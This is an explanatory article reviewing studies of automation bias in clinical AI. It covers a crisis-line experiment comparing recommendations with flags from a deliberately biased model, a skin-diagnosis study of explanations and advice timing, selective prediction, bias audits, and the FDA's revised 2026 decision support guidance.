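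For clinicians and race, the difference between the two wordings is ln 1.54 − ln 1.12, or about 0.32, with a standard error of about 0.28. This is only 1.2 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.25). The table gives the same calculation for each outcome. None of these figures come from the paper.

| Calculated from the published intervals | Recommendation's odds ratio ÷ flag's odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|
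| Clinicians, racial disparity, biased model | 1.38 (0.80–2.36) | 0.25 |
| Clinicians, religious disparity, biased model | 1.89 (1.08–3.30) | 0.03 |
| Non-experts, racial disparity, biased model | 1.52 (0.96–2.40) | 0.07 |
| Non-experts, religious disparity, biased model | 2.07 (1.28–3.34) | 0.003 |
| Clinicians, adherence to biased model | 3.24 (1.75–5.99) | < 0.001 |
| Non-experts, adherence to biased model | 3.86 (2.31–6.45) | < 0.001 |
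| Clinicians, adherence to unbiased model | 1.75 (0.95–3.20) | 0.07 |
| Non-experts, adherence to unbiased model | 2.43 (1.41–4.19) | 0.001 |

There is reasonable evidence that flags prevent religious bias in clinicians' decisions, but little evidence that they prevent racial bias. Combining clinicians and non-experts gives a clearer result for race (p ≈ 0.03), but it treats the two groups as one population. In both groups, there is very strong evidence that people follow the biased model's recommendations more than its flags.

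The adherence results are stronger partly because adherence is a more sensitive measure. In the invented example above, a recommendation raised the rate of police calls by 25 percentage points, but the resulting racial gap was only ten points. The gap was smaller because the model also recommended the police for some white men and medical help for some African-American men. A study of this size can detect a change in adherence much more easily than the smaller racial gap.

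The drawback of flags is also less certain for clinicians than the change from 2.74 to 1.57 suggests (p ≈ 0.07), though it is clear for non-experts.

The same method shows that clinicians made worse decisions with biased recommendations than with no advice, for both race (p ≈ 0.02) and religion (p ≈ 0.04). Among non-experts, the evidence of this effect is strong for religion (p < 0.001) but inconclusive for race (p ≈ 0.13).

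### More than a change of grammar

The two kinds of advice also differed in how often they appeared. The recommendation groups received an instruction for every call, either to contact the police or to send medical help. The flag groups saw a warning on some calls and nothing on the others. Adherence to recommendations therefore compares responses to two opposing instructions, while adherence to flags compares responses to a warning and to no message. Some of the difference in adherence may arise because unflagged calls came with no reassurance. A message on those calls such as "our model rates this call as low risk" would have made the comparison fairer.

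Flags may also work only when the finding does not itself settle the decision. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, the AI's labels named no action but still misled participants, because the label was itself the answer to the question they were asked. Similarly, rewording "diagnose pneumonia" as "signs of pneumonia" on an X-ray would leave a radiologist with much the same suggestion. At the crisis line, participants still had to decide what to do about a risk of violence, although their instructions closely linked that risk to calling the police.

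The decision was also not strictly medical, as Adam and colleagues admit. They reply that clinicians face similar choices with patients who might be violent, such as whether to use restraints or call armed hospital guards. This is a fair defence of the scenario, but deciding when to send police is still outside the clinicians' expertise. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether expertise protects people from biased advice in their own field.

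The non-expert data are also less trustworthy than the clinicians'. The researchers removed 2,347 duplicate responses from non-experts, more than four for each participant they kept, and only 15 from clinicians. They also excluded suspected bots and anyone who finished in under five minutes, but some careless or repeat respondents may have remained. Random clicking would hide real effects, and clicking whatever was recommended would exaggerate adherence. Reassuringly, the clinicians' results show a similar pattern.

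### Biased models and flags outside the experiment

Adam and colleagues deliberately biased their model, GPT-2, which is now very old. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models assigned one of five priority levels to each emergency call in pairs that were identical except for a detail about someone's religious appearance, race or gender. That detail shifted the priority by an average of only 0.015 levels for violent events in progress, but by 0.207 levels for ambiguous calls.

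The shifts went in both directions. In English, signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority by 0.39 levels when he had left a bag in a subway station, but lowered it by 0.23 when he was loitering near a monument. When a man had followed the caller home, describing him as Black lowered the priority by 0.22. These models did not have the consistent bias that Adam and colleagues trained into GPT-2, but identity still affected their answers on ambiguous calls. A mental health crisis with an uncertain risk of violence resembles those calls.

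Hospitals already use flags for violence, though staff usually place them. In *Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity*, Foltz, Badolato and colleagues (2025) studied mental health visits to a children's emergency department. Social workers flagged 19.8% of assessed visits by Black patients as a high risk of aggression, compared with 9.8% for white patients. After adjustment for age, sex and insurance, the odds of a high-risk flag were still 1.71 times as high for Black patients (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 2.35). A high-risk flag triggers an alert at every later visit, even if staff have since judged the patient lower risk.

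These flags don't recommend an action, but they may still affect care. Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues (2023) found in *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record* that staff at three Philadelphia emergency departments ordered fewer laboratory and imaging tests during visits by flagged patients. Foltz and colleagues cite another study in which patients flagged for past violence had higher odds of being physically restrained. Flagged patients differ from others in many ways, so these studies can't show that the flags caused the difference in care. But the studies are a reason to doubt that the crisis-line result would hold for flags that stay in a patient's record for years and can influence many decisions.

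Treating flags as neutral information is also open to a philosophical objection. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) argues that a recommendation contains value judgements about which goals matter and which side effects are acceptable. Descriptive output leaves the choice of action to the user, which Zeiser agrees removes many of the obvious problems. But its designers have still made value judgements in deciding what to measure, which data to use and what counts as fair. With a flag for violence, someone has to decide what counts as violence and how likely it must be before the flag appears. A low threshold catches more of the patients who will turn violent but also flags more who won't. Clinicians can decide whether to act on the flag, but they did not choose the threshold and may not know what it is.

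## Explanations, timing and the choices a hospital makes

In the 2026 skin study, Xu and colleagues varied both the explanation that came with the AI's answer and whether people saw that answer before or after giving their own.

623 lay people decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly. In a separate experiment, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students did a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, helped only by an auto-complete function covering 445 skin diseases. The AI was right about 79% of the time on this task.

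Each participant saw one of four displays, chosen at random. The simplest showed the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The other three added either a heat map of the image regions behind the prediction, a few similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short written explanation by GPT-4V, an early language model that could interpret images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the AI's diagnosis and asked for the reasons behind it, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

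### Lay people followed the explanation either way

Written explanations helped lay people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. The first two columns of figures are the changes in accuracy that the preprint reports, in percentage points, and the last two are calculated from them. Columbia University gives rounded figures of 13% and 21% for written explanations in the published version.

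| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Net change at 83% AI accuracy | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

For written explanations, the net change is 10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1, or about 7.7 points. The loss from a wrong answer was larger than the gain from a right one, but right answers were five times as common. Ghassemi likewise attributed the overall improvement to the quality of the AI, telling Zewe, "We were just able to train very good AI models for this setting."

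With a less accurate AI, the gain would shrink, reaching zero at an accuracy *a* of about 61%, where *a* × 13.4 = (1 − *a*) × 21.1. This assumes that people would trust a less accurate AI just as much, which they might not. A weaker AI would also make some mistakes obvious enough for anyone to catch.

The break-even point is nearly the same for all four displays. Written explanations made both the gain and the loss about 50% larger than a bare prediction did. If only average accuracy mattered, written explanations would be the best choice for any AI good enough to use, although the differences in overall accuracy between the displays were not statistically significant.

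Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistakes. Across all displays, AI raised lay people's accuracy on harmless moles by 11 points. Half the images were melanomas and the overall gain was 6 points, so the gain on melanomas must have been only about one point. Missing a melanoma is the more serious mistake because it can be fatal, while mistaking a harmless mole for cancer leads to an unnecessary appointment.

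The quality of the written explanations also mattered less than it should have. Dermatologists rated each explanation, and when the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar images was clearer for those they rated poor. GPT-4V seldom invented features, but it more often cited ambiguous ones, such as a slight asymmetry in an unusual but harmless mole that the AI had called a melanoma. Someone without medical training has little chance of spotting that kind of error.

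### Physicians resisted right advice too

The diagnosis that physicians listed first was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% of the time with it. They gained most from the bare prediction (25.8 points) and least from written explanations (17.7 points), though this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Written explanations did make physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely. When the AI was wrong, none of the displays changed their accuracy much.

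Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that physicians relied on their own expertise. But a physician who is right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 points, while the lay people started at about 70% and could lose far more. Accuracy also misses some overreliance, because a physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI has followed bad advice without changing the score.

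The physicians also made surprisingly little use of the AI when it was right. They would have scored about 80% by copying its answer every time, but they scored 33%, which implies that they put the correct diagnosis first in only about 40% of the cases where the AI had shown it to them. Some seem to have hedged by listing it second or third, since accuracy counting all three answers rose from 16% to about 60%. Doctors who give a tool little weight lose much of its benefit, even though they will look resilient when it fails.

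The medical students are a better comparison than the lay people because they did the same task as the physicians. They relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants, meaning those who were right only on cases where the AI was right, was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0).

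That measure has a weakness similar to the one in the 2021 study's label "susceptible". Each participant saw only two or three cases with wrong advice. A physician who ignored the AI entirely, and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each case, would get two such cases wrong 78% of the time and could be counted as deferential. Some of the gap between students and physicians may therefore reflect the physicians' better knowledge of skin disease. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were worse at the task before they saw any advice, because weak diagnosticians are more likely to meet the definition.

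### Asking for the clinician's judgment first

In the human-first groups, participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. In the AI-first groups, participants gave a diagnosis with the AI's answer on the screen, then reconsidered it with that answer hidden.

Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher in the AI-first group. Xu told Columbia University that this combination produced "particularly strong deference", but the difference in the preprint was not statistically significant after adjustment (12 points; 95% confidence interval −4 to 29; p = 0.15).

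Combining the four displays gives a more sensitive test. By a rough calculation from the preprint's estimates, seeing the AI first raised the deferential share by about 9 percentage points among lay people (p ≈ 0.001) and 8 among physicians (p ≈ 0.07). The effect is probably real for lay people but less certain for physicians, for whom the measure is also less reliable.

Final accuracy did not differ detectably between the two orders in either experiment. This would be expected if seeing the AI's advice first makes people follow it more both when it is right and when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues call their results "clear evidence" for asking the human first, which is too strong for a change that did not detectably improve accuracy.

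Zewe reports that Ghassemi and her co-authors suggest users commit to a hypothesis before the AI points out other conditions to consider. There is still a reasonable case for this. Ghassemi wants AI to teach users or to catch subtle signs they miss. She warns that if it causes automation bias instead, "when the model is wrong, users can't recover". The suggestion fits one pattern in the skin study, where the AI tended to do better than people on subtle cases and worse on atypical ones. But the AI in the experiment offered a single diagnosis, so the researchers have not tested a tool that offers alternatives.

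Asking clinicians for a judgment before showing them AI advice takes time, and it may lead them to anchor on their own answer. *Calibrating Reliance*, the study of more than 300 medical professionals, used this order throughout. The advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points, and the researchers attribute the neglect of good advice to this anchoring. They had no group that saw the AI advice first, so they can't show that the order caused the neglect.

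Busy clinicians may also skip the step when they need it most. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. The experts did better overall with AI, but they abandoned correct estimates for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. They gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one, which is sensible if the two are about equally good. Under time pressure they gave the AI's estimate more weight and made larger errors by following it.

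### The cost of ignoring good advice

A hospital that tries to reduce overreliance may increase underreliance. If a tool is right 90% of the time, raising clinicians' accuracy by one point on the cases the tool gets right improves overall accuracy nine times as much as raising it by one point on the cases the tool gets wrong. Overreliance is the bigger problem only if clinicians already accept nearly all the good advice, or if the tool's mistakes are especially dangerous.

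In the 2024 head-scan study by Gaube and colleagues, underreliance did more damage than overreliance, which suggests that many clinicians are far from that point. Rejecting correct advice was associated with high uncertainty. Annotations on the scans reduced underreliance, particularly in difficult cases with bleeding, but did not save time.

Explanations also helped dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, raising their accuracy by 2.8 points compared with the same kind of AI without explanations. Written explanations misled lay people, but that is not a reason for a hospital to remove explanations from its radiologists' or dermatologists' tools. Marks on an image may be safer than prose for these users, who can check them quickly, but Ghassemi's studies did not test that directly on specialists.

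The Swedish mammography trial shows that AI support can help in routine care. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists, without more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial compared the overall results of the two screening methods, so it doesn't show how often radiologists followed the AI's mistakes, though the overall results matter more to a hospital choosing between the methods.

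### Advice on request and training

Showing advice only when a clinician asks for it would leave most decisions free of the AI's influence, but a doctor who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. None of Ghassemi's four experiments let participants choose whether to see the advice. Xu and colleagues suggest a variation in which the tool gives a brief rationale in routine cases and more evidence when the clinician disagrees with it. This could catch confident mistakes, but the clinician would have to enter a diagnosis first.

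Hospitals could also train staff on cases where the tool fails. For the skin AI, these would include atypical symptoms and photographs with unexpected features. General warnings about AI error are easier to provide but don't help clinicians decide which advice to doubt. Hospitals would need to update the training whenever the model changed. Showing clinicians too many failures might also make them distrust good advice, since physicians in the X-ray studies rated correct AI advice lower when they had also seen the AI make mistakes.

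### Withholding doubtful predictions

An AI tool can withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Developers usually estimate the benefit by simulation, assuming that clinicians who receive no prediction will decide as they would have without any AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who treat patients in hospital.

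The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. The AI scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which are treated differently. One group saw every score. For the other group, the system hid the doubtful scores and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the decisions for which the system classified the AI's prediction as potentially harmful.

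| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed extra needed ones, about as many as when they saw the wrong predictions. They may have read the lack of a prediction about pneumonia as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Missed treatment may be the more dangerous error in these patients.

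The recovery in accuracy from 50% to 55% is also uncertain. The researchers compared each AI condition with the unaided decisions but did not compare the two AI conditions with each other. The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness may have contributed to the later errors.

Withholding predictions would probably work less well in practice, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide. They hid all the wrong predictions and only a few correct ones. A hospital's system would have to guess which predictions were wrong from the model's uncertainty, so it would show some confident errors and hide more correct advice.

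Experience with clinical decision support may help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used it before, accuracy recovered fully when the system withheld its predictions, and missed treatments rose by only 2 points, compared with 13 points among the others. Jabbour and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory. The experienced group was older and included more physicians, so the difference may have nothing to do with experience of AI.

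### Auditing for bias

The crisis-line study showed that clinicians can pass on a model's bias without noticing it, which is a strong reason to look for bias before deployment. Developers can sometimes reduce bias without lowering overall accuracy. Xu and colleagues did this by training their melanoma model to perform similarly on light and dark skin. The accuracy gap between the two was 2.1 points, compared with 9.1 points for standard training.

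The main difficulty is getting enough data. Of the 108,585 images the researchers collected, only 17% had an expert's label for skin tone, and only 2,420 of those showed dark skin. A hospital auditing a model on its own patients may have far fewer.

A fairer model also doesn't guarantee fairer decisions. Physicians were 4.6 points more accurate on light skin than on dark skin without AI, and 2.9 points more accurate with it. That reduction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and no group used a less fair model for comparison. Xu and colleagues describe earlier work by Groh and colleagues, in which an AI with 84% accuracy reduced physicians' disparities between skin tones and one with 47% accuracy increased them. An audit should therefore examine clinicians' decisions with the tool as well as the tool's predictions.

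### What US regulators now allow

US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, it must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, support a professional's judgment instead of directing it, and let the professional review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026.

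The main change in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails the condition about supporting judgment, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance doesn't explain how developers should judge when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

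The change in FDA guidance would not exempt the kinds of tools that Ghassemi and her co-authors tested from regulation as medical devices. Software that reads X-rays or photographs of skin still counts as a device, as does software that advises patients. Software that gives advice during an emergency call probably would too, because the FDA excludes critical, time-sensitive decisions from the exemption. In less urgent care, though, the guidance makes it easier to sell software that recommends one course of action, and advice worded that way had the most influence in the crisis-line study.

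Lawyers disagree about whether the FDA still takes automation bias into account. *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, an article on the legal news site JD Supra, reports that the agency removed its discussion of automation bias and thereby widened the exemption. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says the agency moved the discussion to a different condition. The FDA's text supports Cooley. The discussion has moved from the condition about supporting judgment to the condition about reviewing the basis for a recommendation, where the FDA defines automation bias, warns that it increases when a decision is urgent, and lists the level of automation among the factors it considers.

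The exemption therefore depends heavily on clinicians being able to check the software's reasoning. The FDA recommends telling them which data the developers used, how well the software performed in validation studies, and what information about the patient is missing. In the skin study, GPT-4V's explanations listed reasons for one diagnosis, and lay people found them persuasive even when the diagnosis was wrong. Details about data and validation might give a clinician better grounds for doubt, but Ghassemi and her co-authors have not tested whether this information helps anyone catch a mistake.
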